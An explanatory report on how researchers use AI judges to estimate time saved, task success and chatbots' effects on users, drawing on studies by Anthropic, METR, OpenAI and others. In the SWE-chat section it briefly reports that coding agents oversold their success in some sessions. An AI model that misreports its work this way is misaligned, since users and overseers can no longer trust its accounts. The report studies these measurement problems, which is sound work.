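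Incentives also affect how long people take. METR asks its contractors to finish as quickly as possible, while a developer logging hours on an ordinary ticket may have no reason to hurry. Becker and colleagues cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour and believe this changed who took part. They also found that more developers were refusing to join because they didn't want to work without AI. This is making it harder to collect human times for unaided work, which more measurements now depend on.

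### Anthropic's ticket test

Anthropic compared Claude's estimates with recorded times for 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects. The tasks came from Jira, a program that teams use to track their work. Each task had the developer's own estimate and the time the developer eventually logged. Claude saw only the task's title and description.

| Estimator | Rank correlation with logged time | Log correlation with logged time |
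|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Claude ranked the tickets by how long they would take almost as well as the developers did. If task times follow a bell curve on a log scale, Claude's rank correlation of 0.44 means it would put two randomly chosen tickets in the right order about 65% of the time. The developers' correlation of 0.50 corresponds to about 67%, and guessing at random would get 50%.

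The log correlations are further apart. When squared, they show that the developers' estimates account for 45% of the variation in log times and Claude's for 21%. Anthropic describes Claude's estimates as "only slightly worse" than the developers', which is fair for the ranking but understates the gap in log correlation. The developers had the advantage of knowing the code and having seen how long similar tickets took. They may also have tended to log times close to their own forecasts, which would inflate their score.

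Giving Claude ten solved examples, a natural way to teach a judge the right scale, had a small and mixed effect. The log correlation rose by 0.02, which could be chance, while the rank correlation fell by 0.05.

Claude also compressed the range, giving short tasks too much time and long tasks too little. Some compression is reasonable, because when a ticket's description gives little indication of whether the work takes an hour or a week, guessing near the average keeps the typical error small. But compression distorts comparisons. Anthropic's published averages range from between 0.3 and 0.5 hours for food preparation and a few other categories to 2.0 hours for management tasks, and Anthropic expects the real differences to be larger. If the times with AI assistance are right, compression also makes the estimated speedup too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. Overall, Claude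 overestimated more often than it underestimated.

The ticket test differs from the measurement it is meant to support. For the tickets, Claude had to give a number without explaining it, whereas for conversations it reads the whole exchange and writes a few sentences of reasoning before answering. The extra information should help, but a transcript also contains everything the AI wrote, and a judge may mistake a long answer for a large job. The test doesn't show which effect is stronger, and it covers only software.

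In its other test, Anthropic ran differently worded versions of the unaided-time prompt on 1,800 conversations each. One version referred to an "employee with appropriate skills", for instance, and another to a "human worker" competent in the field. The logarithms of the time estimates had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions, so small changes in wording barely affect which tasks Claude estimates to be long.

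This is evidence that the estimates are stable, not that they are accurate, and the wordings describe nearly the same worker anyway. A more informative test would compare estimates for the person who maintains the code with estimates for a contractor new to it. A good judge should give very different answers for the two, given the gap that Kwa and colleagues found.

### METR's study of its own staff

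METR's February 2026 study used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR technical staff produced in January. GPT-4o summarized what the agent did at each step, keeping the code changes in full. GPT-5 then judged from the shortened transcript which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for them. Both models are OpenAI's and Claude Code is Anthropic's, so this wasn't self-measurement, although METR used Anthropic's definition of the speedup factor.

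For the validation sample, four staff members estimated the unaided time for 26 of their own transcripts. One staff member estimated eight more from the resulting code changes and issue descriptions alone. The log correlation between the judge's estimates and these 34 was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.91 by a standard calculation. That interval may be too narrow, because the calculation assumes 34 independent cases and the estimates came from only a handful of people.

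The judge's estimate was typically within a factor of two to three of the human figure, and usually above it. METR suggests several reasons. The judge tended to count a task as successful when the user left without complaining. It read each transcript separately, so it could count work that the user undid or repeated in a later session. Agents also split jobs into small steps that a person would skip. METR's staff specialize, and they do their usual tasks faster than a generic experienced engineer would.

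Nobody timed these tasks without AI, so the 0.83 measures agreement between the AI judge's guesses and the staff's guesses. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite research showing that people tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. Some of the judge's estimates may therefore look too high because the staff's were too low.

One check did compare the judge's estimates with recorded data. For one staff member, the number of lines of code added and deleted per day accounted for about 46% of the variation in the judge's daily estimates. This supports the estimates, but only weakly, because lines of code vary in difficulty and some work never reaches the shared code.

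The speedup factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest factor ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel raises the factor because the work of several sessions is divided by one person's minutes. METR also asked several staff members at the end of the day how much faster Claude Code had made them, and all of their answers were below the figures based on the judge.

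METR treats the time-savings factors as a soft upper limit on the real gain, partly because people give an agent the tasks they expect it to do well. It considers the method good enough to tell a factor of 1 from 10 or 100. Finer distinctions are doubtful, because if the judge's estimates of how long the work takes without AI are three times too long, a measured factor of 4 is really about 1.3.

### Why these correlations can't be ranked

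METR notes that its figure of 0.83 is higher than the 0.67 for developers and the 0.46 to 0.48 for Claude in Anthropic's ticket test. But METR's judge had a summary of the work and the code itself, while Anthropic's had only a title and a description. METR also compared its judge's estimates with people's guesses, whereas Anthropic used logged hours. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that METR had the better judge or that GPT-5 estimates time better than developers do.

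The mix of tasks matters too. A correlation depends on how large the errors are relative to the spread of the true times. If the errors are unrelated to the true times, then on a log scale

r = s / √(s² + e²),

where s is the spread of the true times and e is the spread of the judge's errors, both as standard deviations. Suppose a judge's errors have a typical size of a factor of 2.5. On a set of tasks whose true times typically differ from the average by a factor of 4, its log correlation is 0.83. On a more uniform set, where the factor is 1.6, the same judge with the same errors gets 0.46.

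These spreads are invented, but they show that two equally accurate judges could get results as far apart as METR's and Anthropic's. A researcher can raise a correlation just by adding some two-minute and two-week tasks to the test. A fair comparison requires both judges to estimate the same tasks from the same information. Reporting the typical error as a factor, as METR did, also helps because that figure depends less on the mix of tasks.

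### Other tests of models as time estimators

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of models on shared tasks. It asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro how many minutes an expert would need for each task, giving them full task descriptions and reference examples covering the expected range of difficulty. On 500 real software issues, which human annotators had sorted into four bands from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours, both models' estimates spanned too narrow a range and separated the longer bands poorly. On challenges from hacking competitions, both models got the order broadly right but consistently overestimated the times. These results resemble Anthropic's with a different model, and in both cases the errors persisted despite examples in the prompt.

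Liu and colleagues had a better method for these tasks. They worked out each task's difficulty from which AI models could solve it, then converted difficulty into hours using METR's human completion times. On the hacking challenges, 92% of the resulting estimates were between half and twice the recorded time. The method needs many models to attempt the same task and a reliable way to score the attempts, whereas an ordinary conversation contains only one attempt and no score.

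Johnston and colleagues tested their judge on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers, and were again generally too long. Johnston and colleagues point out that this is partly because the five fastest people on a competition site are not typical. The recorded times for the hacking challenges in *BRIDGE* are also unusually short, since they are those of the first solver.

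A larger concern is that the Codeforces test offers little support for estimates around eight hours, because contest problems are much shorter than a working day. Johnston and colleagues rely on that threshold when they report that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one request estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Few long tasks have measured human completion times, and METR describes its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set of tasks.

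METR has since checked Claude's estimates in a setting closer to their real use. In the outside-research pilot described earlier, it used Claude's estimates of how long the work in Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026 would have taken a person without AI. It first compared Claude's judgments with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. Anthropic reports that the two correlated but gives no figure, and METR was still completing its write-up at the start of December 2026. The size and direction of the errors will matter more than the size of the correlation.

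Newer judges may do better than the ones in these tests. In the ticket test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a higher correlation than Sonnet 4. In *AgentTime*, the 2026 agents' forecasts of their own running time were usually too high, but they rose roughly in proportion to the actual times across 222 tasks. It is still unknown whether the same holds for their estimates of human time, and repeating the ticket test with a current model would be an easy way to find out.

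### How errors carry through to the savings

Errors in the unaided and aided times can combine. For a set of conversations averaging 3.1 hours (186 minutes) unaided and 15.4 minutes aided, the table shows what happens if the judge's estimate of the unaided time is twice the true time, if users spent another 30 minutes checking the work outside the chat, or both.

| Assumption | Unaided time | Aided time | Time savings | Speedup factor |
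|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates are right | 186 min | 15.4 min | 92% | 12 |
| True unaided time is half the estimate | 93 min | 15.4 min | 83% | 6 |
| 30 unseen minutes of checking | 186 min | 45.4 min | 76% | 4 |
| Both | 93 min | 45.4 min | 51% | 2 |

METR's judge was typically off by a factor of two to three, usually too high, so halving the unaided time is not an extreme assumption. The 30 minutes is only an assumption too, and it would be far too much for a recipe but could be too little for a contract. As in the curriculum example, the unseen minutes distort the result more than the doubled estimate does, yet researchers have put more effort into testing the unaided time.

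The savings figure in the table comes from dividing one average by another, which is convenient for illustration but doesn't describe a typical conversation. Suppose the set contains two conversations. One turns 360 minutes of work into 20, and the other turns 12 minutes into 10.8. The averages are still 186 and 15.4 minutes, which gives savings of 92%. But the first user saved 94% and the second saved 10%, which averages 52%. The 92% is the share of total work time that AI saved, and it depends mostly on the long task.

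Researchers who publish these figures therefore need to state how they combined the conversations. In Anthropic's November 2025 study, the median conversation had estimated time savings of 84%, while the median across O*NET tasks was 81%. These two medians are close, but they could differ more in other data.

### Ranking tasks and stating levels

The evidence better supports using a judge to rank kinds of work than to estimate hours. For a single pair of tasks, the ranking is only moderately better than chance. Averages over thousands of conversations should do better, because random errors largely cancel. If legal conversations average 1.8 hours and food preparation half an hour, the order is probably right. But the difference between the 1.8 hours Anthropic reports for legal tasks and the 1.7 for education tasks could easily come from the judge treating one kind of document as slower to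 write than another, an error that averaging doesn't remove.

An estimate such as "1.8 hours" or "12 times faster" is accurate only if the judge's scale is right, and a correlation can't show that. Checking the scale requires timed work by a clearly described group of people in the same field. Almost all the published tests cover software and related technical tasks. Financial modeling is an exception, and the evidence there is discouraging. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, tried AI-based time estimates and dropped them as not reliable enough. It instead used human estimates of how long each model would take someone with about three years' modeling experience who had built similar models before. The estimators split each model into steps, gave a range for each step and added up the midpoints. These estimates are still guesses, but readers can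 see whose time they describe and can dispute individual steps.

A judge's errors can cancel out in comparisons over time. If a judge estimates that every task would take a person twice as long without AI as it really would, measured speedups of 6 for an old model and 12 for a new one are really 3 and 6, but the new model's speedup is still twice the old one's. The error cancels only if the judge, the prompt and the kinds of tasks stay the same, and the tasks may change because people tend to give better models harder work.

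An experiment can avoid estimating how long a task would take without AI by giving every participant the same task. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all tried to make the same machine-learning program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, which METR assigned at random. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8. The result covers only one task and compares two models, so it can't show how much time either saves over working without AI.

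## Judging whether the work succeeded

AI saves time only if the work it helps produce is usable. A teacher who spends 11 minutes with Claude on a curriculum and then throws it away has lost 11 minutes, however long a professional would have needed to write it. Researchers also use judges to assess whether the work in a transcript succeeded, and they can use these assessments to discount estimates of time saved and economic growth.

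### Four meanings of success

"Success" can mean that the model finished the task, that the user seemed content, that the result was correct, or that someone used it. Suppose a manager asks a model for a spreadsheet formula to calculate overtime pay and replies "Perfect, thanks" to the one it writes. But the formula applies the wrong rate on public holidays, and the manager never uses it because the payroll software already has its own. The model finished the task and the manager seemed content, but the result was wrong and went unused.

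A transcript usually shows whether the model produced what the user asked for, but it shows whether the user was satisfied only if they comment. Whether a judge can tell from the transcript that the output is correct depends on the task. It can check a sum, and it can often read test results in a coding session, but it can't check advice about a lease without seeing the lease. People mostly use the output after the chat ends, so the transcript rarely shows whether they used it. Coding sessions are a partial exception, because the user or the agent may commit the code (save the change in the project's history) during the session.

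### Anthropic's first success rates

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) had Claude judge whether it had completed the task in a million Claude.ai conversations and a million records from Anthropic's API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. All the data came from one week in November 2025. Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of the Claude.ai conversations and 49% of the API records.

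A Claude.ai record can contain a whole conversation, but an API record contains only one prompt and one response, because nothing in the data links a request to earlier ones. Appel and colleagues suggest that users do better on Claude.ai because they can clarify what they want and correct mistakes. The short records could also lower the API's measured success rate even if the work is equally good, since some come from the middle of a longer session. If a job takes four exchanges and only the last delivers the result, a judge given the whole job can record one success out of one, while a judge given each exchange separately may record one out of four. This problem has probably grown. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), Claude Code now accounts for a large share of sampled API traffic, and it splits coding work into smaller pieces.

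Differences in the tasks don't easily explain the gap. Claude was less likely to judge longer tasks successful, but it estimated that the API tasks were shorter, averaging 1.7 hours for a person working unaided, compared with 3.1 hours on Claude.ai. Coding is more common on the API, but even software conversations on Claude.ai had a 61% success rate. The 18-point gap is therefore poor evidence that Claude serves businesses worse than it serves consumers.

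Success rates are also hard to compare between subjects. Conversations about managing personal life had a success rate of 78%, compared with 61% for software. Appel and colleagues connect the lower rates with harder tasks, which may be right, but software failures are also easier to see. A program that crashes usually produces an error message that the user pastes into the chat, whereas a bad plan for a family budget may fail weeks later.

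Appel and colleagues also found that Claude's judgments of success matched human ratings better when the prompt asked a simple question than when it asked a more elaborate one. Asking Claude to reason before answering substantially improved its time estimates and its ratings of how independently the AI worked, but not its success judgments, so they dropped that step for success. The comparison was small, however. A human researcher rated a few Claude.ai transcripts that Anthropic had permission to read because the users had submitted feedback. For the API, the team used internal and synthetic data. Appel and colleagues claim only "directional accuracy" for the measure, and users who submit feedback may differ from the many who don't.

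### When the user says nothing

A transcript can look the same whether the user stopped typing because they got what they wanted or because they gave up and asked a colleague.

In its study of its own staff, METR told the judge to count work as an implicit success if the user moved to a new topic without complaining, but to give no credit if the agent visibly failed and the user then left. The judge still tended to count work as successful when users left without comment. METR didn't validate the success judgments separately, although its validation sample included some failed tasks.

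*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter rule. The researchers collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from public software projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each session from 0 to 100, and its prompt listed a user leaving silently after an unresolved error as a bad sign. This handles cases where the error is visible. If the agent says the job is done and the user never replies, the judge has to rely largely on the agent's own account. The paper cites an analysis by Transluce, an AI research group, that found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of these sessions. That rate is low, but it can include only overselling that is detectable from the logs.

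The success rate can be very uncertain when many users give no feedback. Suppose users confirm success in 30 sessions out of 100, report failure in 10 and say nothing in 60. The true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, and a better prompt can't narrow that range much if the transcripts don't contain the answer. A company could instead ask a random sample of the silent users whether they got what they wanted. If two-thirds said yes, the estimated overall rate would be 70%. The company could also check whether people came back the next day with the same request.

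SWE-chat's logs are tied to commits, so they may miss failed sessions that users abandoned before saving anything. Baumann and colleagues calculated that the average score, 73.2 in their data, would fall to 65.9 if 10% of all sessions were missing and would have scored zero, and to 51.2 if 30% were.

### Judged and verified success in Claude Code

When users don't say whether the work succeeded, one option is to count it as a success only if there is positive evidence, as Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) does. The study covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, so it leaves out much of the automated use.

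Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript and decided whether the user had succeeded, partially succeeded, failed or had no clear goal. It chose the last option for about 7.7% of sessions, which Anthropic left out of the success rates. The human coders in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* had no such option, and they disagreed about how to rate chats that contained no task. Anthropic calls a "succeeded" verdict judged success. A separate prompt had Claude look for evidence of success, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work, or the user's explicit approval. Anthropic counts a session as a verified success if it has both a "succeeded" verdict and at least one hard signal of this kind.

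Claude looked for the evidence in the same transcript, and no person verified it, despite the name. But program output showing that all tests passed is much harder to misread than a user's mood.

The success rate depends heavily on how success is measured. Among people in software occupations, 34% of the sessions that produced code were verified successes, while 89% were at least partial successes. The 55-point gap includes work that was only partly done, good work that left no hard evidence, and any failures that Claude misclassified as successes. The rates alone don't show how much each contributes.

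The study's main finding is that people who know more about their task succeed more often. Claude rated each user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale, and Anthropic compared sessions that matched on type of work, subject, estimated value, month and broad occupation group. A session counted as having "hit trouble" if the transcript contained firm evidence of problems, such as errors, failed tests or repeated attempts.

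| Outcome | Novices | Users with higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80% to 81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5% to 7% (everyone else) |

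Part of this pattern may come from the measurement. Claude rates expertise partly by what the user asks it to verify. A user who writes "run the tests before you finish" may get a higher expertise rating, and the same instruction puts a test result in the transcript, where it can count as a hard signal. Verified success could therefore rise with rated expertise even if the code were no better. The rate of at least partial success doesn't require a hard signal and also rises, which is helpful evidence that measurement doesn't explain the whole pattern. But it rises by only about a fifth, while verified success roughly doubles.

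"Abandoned" also covers only troubled sessions that Claude judged to be failures and in which nobody wrote any code. A session where the user gave up after the agent produced 200 useless lines would not be in the 19%.

### Checking the judge against the logs

Claude Code automatically records whether a session added or deleted lines of code, so Anthropic could check some of Claude's labels against a record that didn't depend on a model. More than 90% of the sessions that Claude labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes in the logs. This is stronger evidence than agreement between two readers of a transcript, because the logs would show a mistake that both readers made.

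The figure supports the labels for kinds of work, however, not the success judgments, because an agent changes a program's code whether it repairs the program or breaks it. The figure also doesn't show how many sessions with code changes Claude put under another label.

Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agreed with "a strong reference model" on the majority of sessions. This is much weaker evidence, because both models read the same text and an agent's overconfident claim of success could mislead both. Chance alone can also produce majority agreement when one label is common. Anthropic points out that human labels may not be a reliable standard either, because many Claude Code sessions are too long and complex for people to assess. That makes automatic records more valuable.

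Managers illustrate how a hard signal can favor one group. Among the ten largest occupational groups, they had the highest verified success rate in sessions that produced code, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic suggests that skill at managing people may carry over to directing an agent. It also suggests that managers may be more likely to say when they got what they asked for, and this explicit approval counts toward verification.

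A small difference in habits would be enough to produce the managers' lead. Suppose managers and engineers truly succeed in 60% of sessions. If engineers leave a hard signal in 50% of their successes and managers in 55%, their verified rates will be 30% and 33%. Anthropic adds that even if Claude mislabeled some people as managers, the delegation style that made them look like managers tends to go with success. But that style may include confirming that the work is done. Recalculating the rates using only tests and commits would show how much of the managers' lead depends on what they say.

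### What happened to the code

Anthropic couldn't tell whether people kept the code Claude wrote, but SWE-chat links each session to the project's history, which makes this possible to check. Its judge gave 87.5% of sessions a score of at least 50, and Baumann and colleagues conclude that agents generally fulfill users' requests. Yet only 59% of the code agents produced survived into users' commits. Users decided not to commit most of the rest.

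These figures are compatible, because a session can succeed after the user rejects two drafts, and many sessions aren't meant to produce code. The threshold is also lenient, since the rubric's band from 50 to 69 covers work with a known defect or a significant part missing. But people used far less than 87.5% of the agents' work.

Code that users keep isn't necessarily correct. In sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the committed code, 65% of its output survived, compared with 56% where the user and the agent both contributed. But commits from the first group introduced about three times as many security flaws per line. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher survival rate may mean the agent did better work or that users checked it less carefully.

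They also compared the judge's scores with those of two people on 100 sessions. The intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only if raters give identical scores and not just the same ranking, was 0.60 between the judge and the human ratings and 0.50 between the two people. The people ranked the sessions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.76, but one scored more generously than the other. Such a difference can change the percentage of sessions counted as "successful".

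The judge's score of 0.60 doesn't show that it was more accurate than a person. It was compared with the average of the two people's ratings, which is steadier than either person's alone. Baumann and colleagues also tried several models and prompts on the same sessions and picked the best, so the result probably includes some luck.

Complaints are also difficult evidence, because a complaint is often just a step toward a usable result. Users interrupted or pushed back on about half of their prompts in the Claude Code sessions, even though most SWE-chat sessions got good scores. Models can also miss complaints. The two human labellers agreed 94% of the time on whether a message was pushback, while the small, cheap model that labelled the full dataset matched the final human labels 79% of the time.

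### How well models grade finished work

Benchmarks can test how well a model judges correctness directly, which is a different skill from reading a user's reactions. *GDPval* (2025) is OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Experts in each occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by models, and chose the better one. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so OpenAI also trained an experimental automated grader. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, the grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts themselves.

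If random choices would agree about half the time, the grader's agreement was 16 points above chance and the experts' was 21, so the five-point gap is about a quarter of the experts' margin over chance. The experts also agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons, which is too low to provide a sharp standard of good work for any judge.

Automated raters agree with people much more when the criteria are specific. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents doing professional tasks, uses pass/fail checks such as whether a calculated value falls within a set tolerance. Its automated rater agreed with people on 96.2% of judgments, and people agreed with each other on 99.8%. The rater is useful, but it disagreed with a person about 19 times as often as another person did. Agreement is lower on open-ended work. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), automated scores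 for answers to business cases had a rank correlation of 0.54 with human scores, close to the correlation among the human graders. When the graders reviewed the automated grading, they approved 96% of it, which suggests that getting a person to approve a score is a much easier test than matching the score that person would have given independently.

Ordinary conversations don't include a list of checks. A judge has to infer what the user would have wanted to check and then assess the result, often without the user's files. It may also be lenient toward its own model's work. Success rates from self-measurement are therefore likely to be less accurate than the *MKA* result suggests.

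### Good conversations and actual sales

Even an accurate assessment of quality may not predict what happens next. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge's scores with payments on a Chinese matchmaking platform, where consultants sell subscriptions to parents seeking partners for their adult children. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 60 conversations led by human consultants on seven qualities, and 25 of the conversations had ended in a payment.

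The overall score had a rank correlation of 0.27 with payment. Given one conversation that led to a sale and one that didn't, the judge would score the sale higher about 65% of the time. Some individual qualities correlated more strongly with payment than the overall score did. The correlation was 0.37 for finding out what the customer needed and 0.35 for good pacing, but only 0.02 for remembering earlier parts of the conversation. Including qualities that don't matter dilutes the score, which may help explain why an elaborate question about success did worse than a simple one in Anthropic's test. But with only 60 conversations, the difference between 0.27 and 0.37 could be due to chance.

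Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to the choice of qualities rather than to the judge, and argue that human raters using the same list would have had the same problem. That seems plausible for memory, since a consultant can remember everything and still not make a sale. Human scores for the same conversations would help settle the question.

In their pilot of 14 conversations, those that didn't lead to a deal had higher average scores. But the pilot mixed human consultants with an AI one that scored well on memory, and humans made all three deals. The pattern reversed once the study included only humans. Anyone who pools success rates from different products could make the same mistake.

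Payment is easy to observe, but it measures success for the company. A parent who buys a subscription under pressure counts as a success, and one who sensibly declines counts as a failure. Confirmed payments were also rare, at about one in 186 conversations in the full set, so even a conversation with a high score would usually not have led to a sale.

### Ranking the signals

The table orders the signals from the hardest to misread to the easiest.

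| Signal | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcome outside the chat, such as a payment | Someone acted | Whether the work was correct, and whether the AI made the difference |
| Commit in the project's history | Someone saved the code | Hidden flaws, later removal, and work other than code |
| Passing tests or specific checks | The work meets the conditions tested | Conditions that nobody tested, and badly written tests |
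| User's explicit approval | The user was content at that moment | Errors the user didn't notice, and users who rarely comment |
| User's complaint | The user wanted something changed | Whether the agent fixed it later |
| Judge's verdict without a hard signal | The transcript reads like a success | Failures that leave no trace in the text |
| Silence | The user stopped typing | The reason |

The most reliable signals of success are available for only a few kinds of work. Coding produces tests and commits, but a conversation about a lease produces neither. If a company published only verified successes, coding would look better than legal advice because it leaves more evidence. Reporting how many sessions had each signal for each kind of work, and counting sessions with no signal as unknown, would be more informative.

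## Measuring effects on users' emotions, beliefs and decisions

Companies also use judges to study how chatbots affect the people who talk to them. These studies can measure what the model did, what the user expressed, or what changed in the user's life. Suppose a woman describes an argument with her sister, the model calls the sister "toxic", and the woman replies, "You're right, I'm done with her." The transcript shows what each of them said, but not whether the woman stopped speaking to her sister or would have done so anyway. Someone would have to ask her later to find out whether she did. Measuring the chatbot's effect requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to different versions of it, or to no chatbot.

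### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined transcripts with surveys and an experiment in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote 25 classifiers, each of which prompts a model with one question about a text. Five broad classifiers check for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and dependence. The other twenty check for specific acts, such as a user seeking support or the assistant calling the user "honey", and run only if a related broad classifier returns a positive result. The team ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations, and no one read the conversations.

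The study compared randomly chosen users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, with people who had ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The sample therefore did not represent typical ChatGPT use. Of the roughly 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The signs that the classifiers detect were concentrated in the top tenth, where a few people triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations, and an average over all users would hide this pattern.

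Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples. Better support comes from about 400 users who also answered a survey, because those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. The survey answers are evidence from outside the transcripts, though they still concern what users express.

The team recruited 2,539 people for the experiment, and 981 finished it. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The team randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to receive personal topics, practical topics or no topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

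Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice. This could explain why, in an earlier sample of about 400,000 ordinary conversations, most classifiers responded three to ten times as often to voice as to text. When the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text in an experiment, they found no clear evidence that voice makes people more emotional. The assistant's messages triggered the classifiers more often in text than in either of the two voices.

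The experiment also measured the model's behavior separately from the users'. The engaging voice used more emotional language than the neutral one, but its users didn't consistently do the same. Participants given personal topics triggered more classifiers than those with no set topic, and they reported more loneliness but less emotional dependence. A count of emotional messages is therefore a poor measure of harm. The comparisons of loneliness and dependence are adjusted for how long people used ChatGPT. The assigned version may have affected that time, so these comparisons are weaker evidence of cause and effect than a simple comparison of random groups.

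Phang and colleagues regret that their study had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants ended the month less lonely but also socializing less, and without such a group the study can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. The study also didn't randomly assign how long participants used ChatGPT. Longer use was associated with a larger fall in socializing, but the correlation was only −0.22, so usage time accounts for about 5% of the variation. People who socialized less at the start also tended to use ChatGPT slightly more.

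The scoring rule can exaggerate the link between heavy use and emotion. In the experiment, a conversation counted as positive if any message did. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 5% of five-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and include an analysis that adjusts for it. For the 3 million ordinary conversations, the judge scored each conversation as a whole, which avoids this problem.

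### Signs of a mental-health crisis

The most widely applicable figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble.

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
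| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Of those, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million, with some people in more than one group. These figures count people whose messages contained possible signs, not people with a diagnosis. OpenAI says that the estimates may change materially as it revises its definitions, and that it accepts some false alarms to catch enough real cases.

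The same post reports that clinicians judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Their agreement does not show how often users the system flagged were really in crisis, so it is not a check on these rates.

Even for the responses, the percentage agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how common each verdict was. If clinicians found half of the responses undesirable, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they found a fifth undesirable, chance would produce 68% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

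OpenAI also reports that an update reduced undesired responses. Its automated estimate for recent traffic was a fall of 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones. Both results show a reduction, but neither can be used to check the size of the other, because the automated estimate compares the update with the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. Both measure the model's responses and don't show whether users fared better.

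OpenAI's February 2026 post *An update on our mental health-related work* describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but it doesn't update the rates.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines whether Claude might lead people away from their own judgment. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the study mainly measures the potential for each of these. For example, a model that confirms a user's belief in a government plot creates severe potential for distorted beliefs, whether or not the user becomes more convinced.

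The researchers sampled about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of the three kinds of distortion in these conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It used the same scale for four risk factors: the user's vulnerability, attachment to the AI, reliance on it, and treatment of it as an authority.

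Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe vulnerability was more common, appearing in about one in 300 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus matched 74% of these 350 ratings exactly and came within one level on 96%. But a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe", so the 96% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. One-level errors also matter because the headline rates count only severe cases. Since only one person rated the conversations, Opus's agreement with a human can't be compared with the agreement between two humans.

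The 50 conversations came from chats that users had submitted with feedback, and the researchers deliberately included many severe cases. This is a sensible way to test whether Claude recognizes severity, but it gives little evidence of how often Claude rates ordinary chats as severe, which strongly affects the headline rates.

Some of the judge's mistakes are visible in the results. The authority scale was meant to find users who treat the AI as their superior, but the second most common pattern in the conversations it flagged was users requiring the AI to call them "Master". The flagged conversations also included code comments such as "Problem solved, my master".

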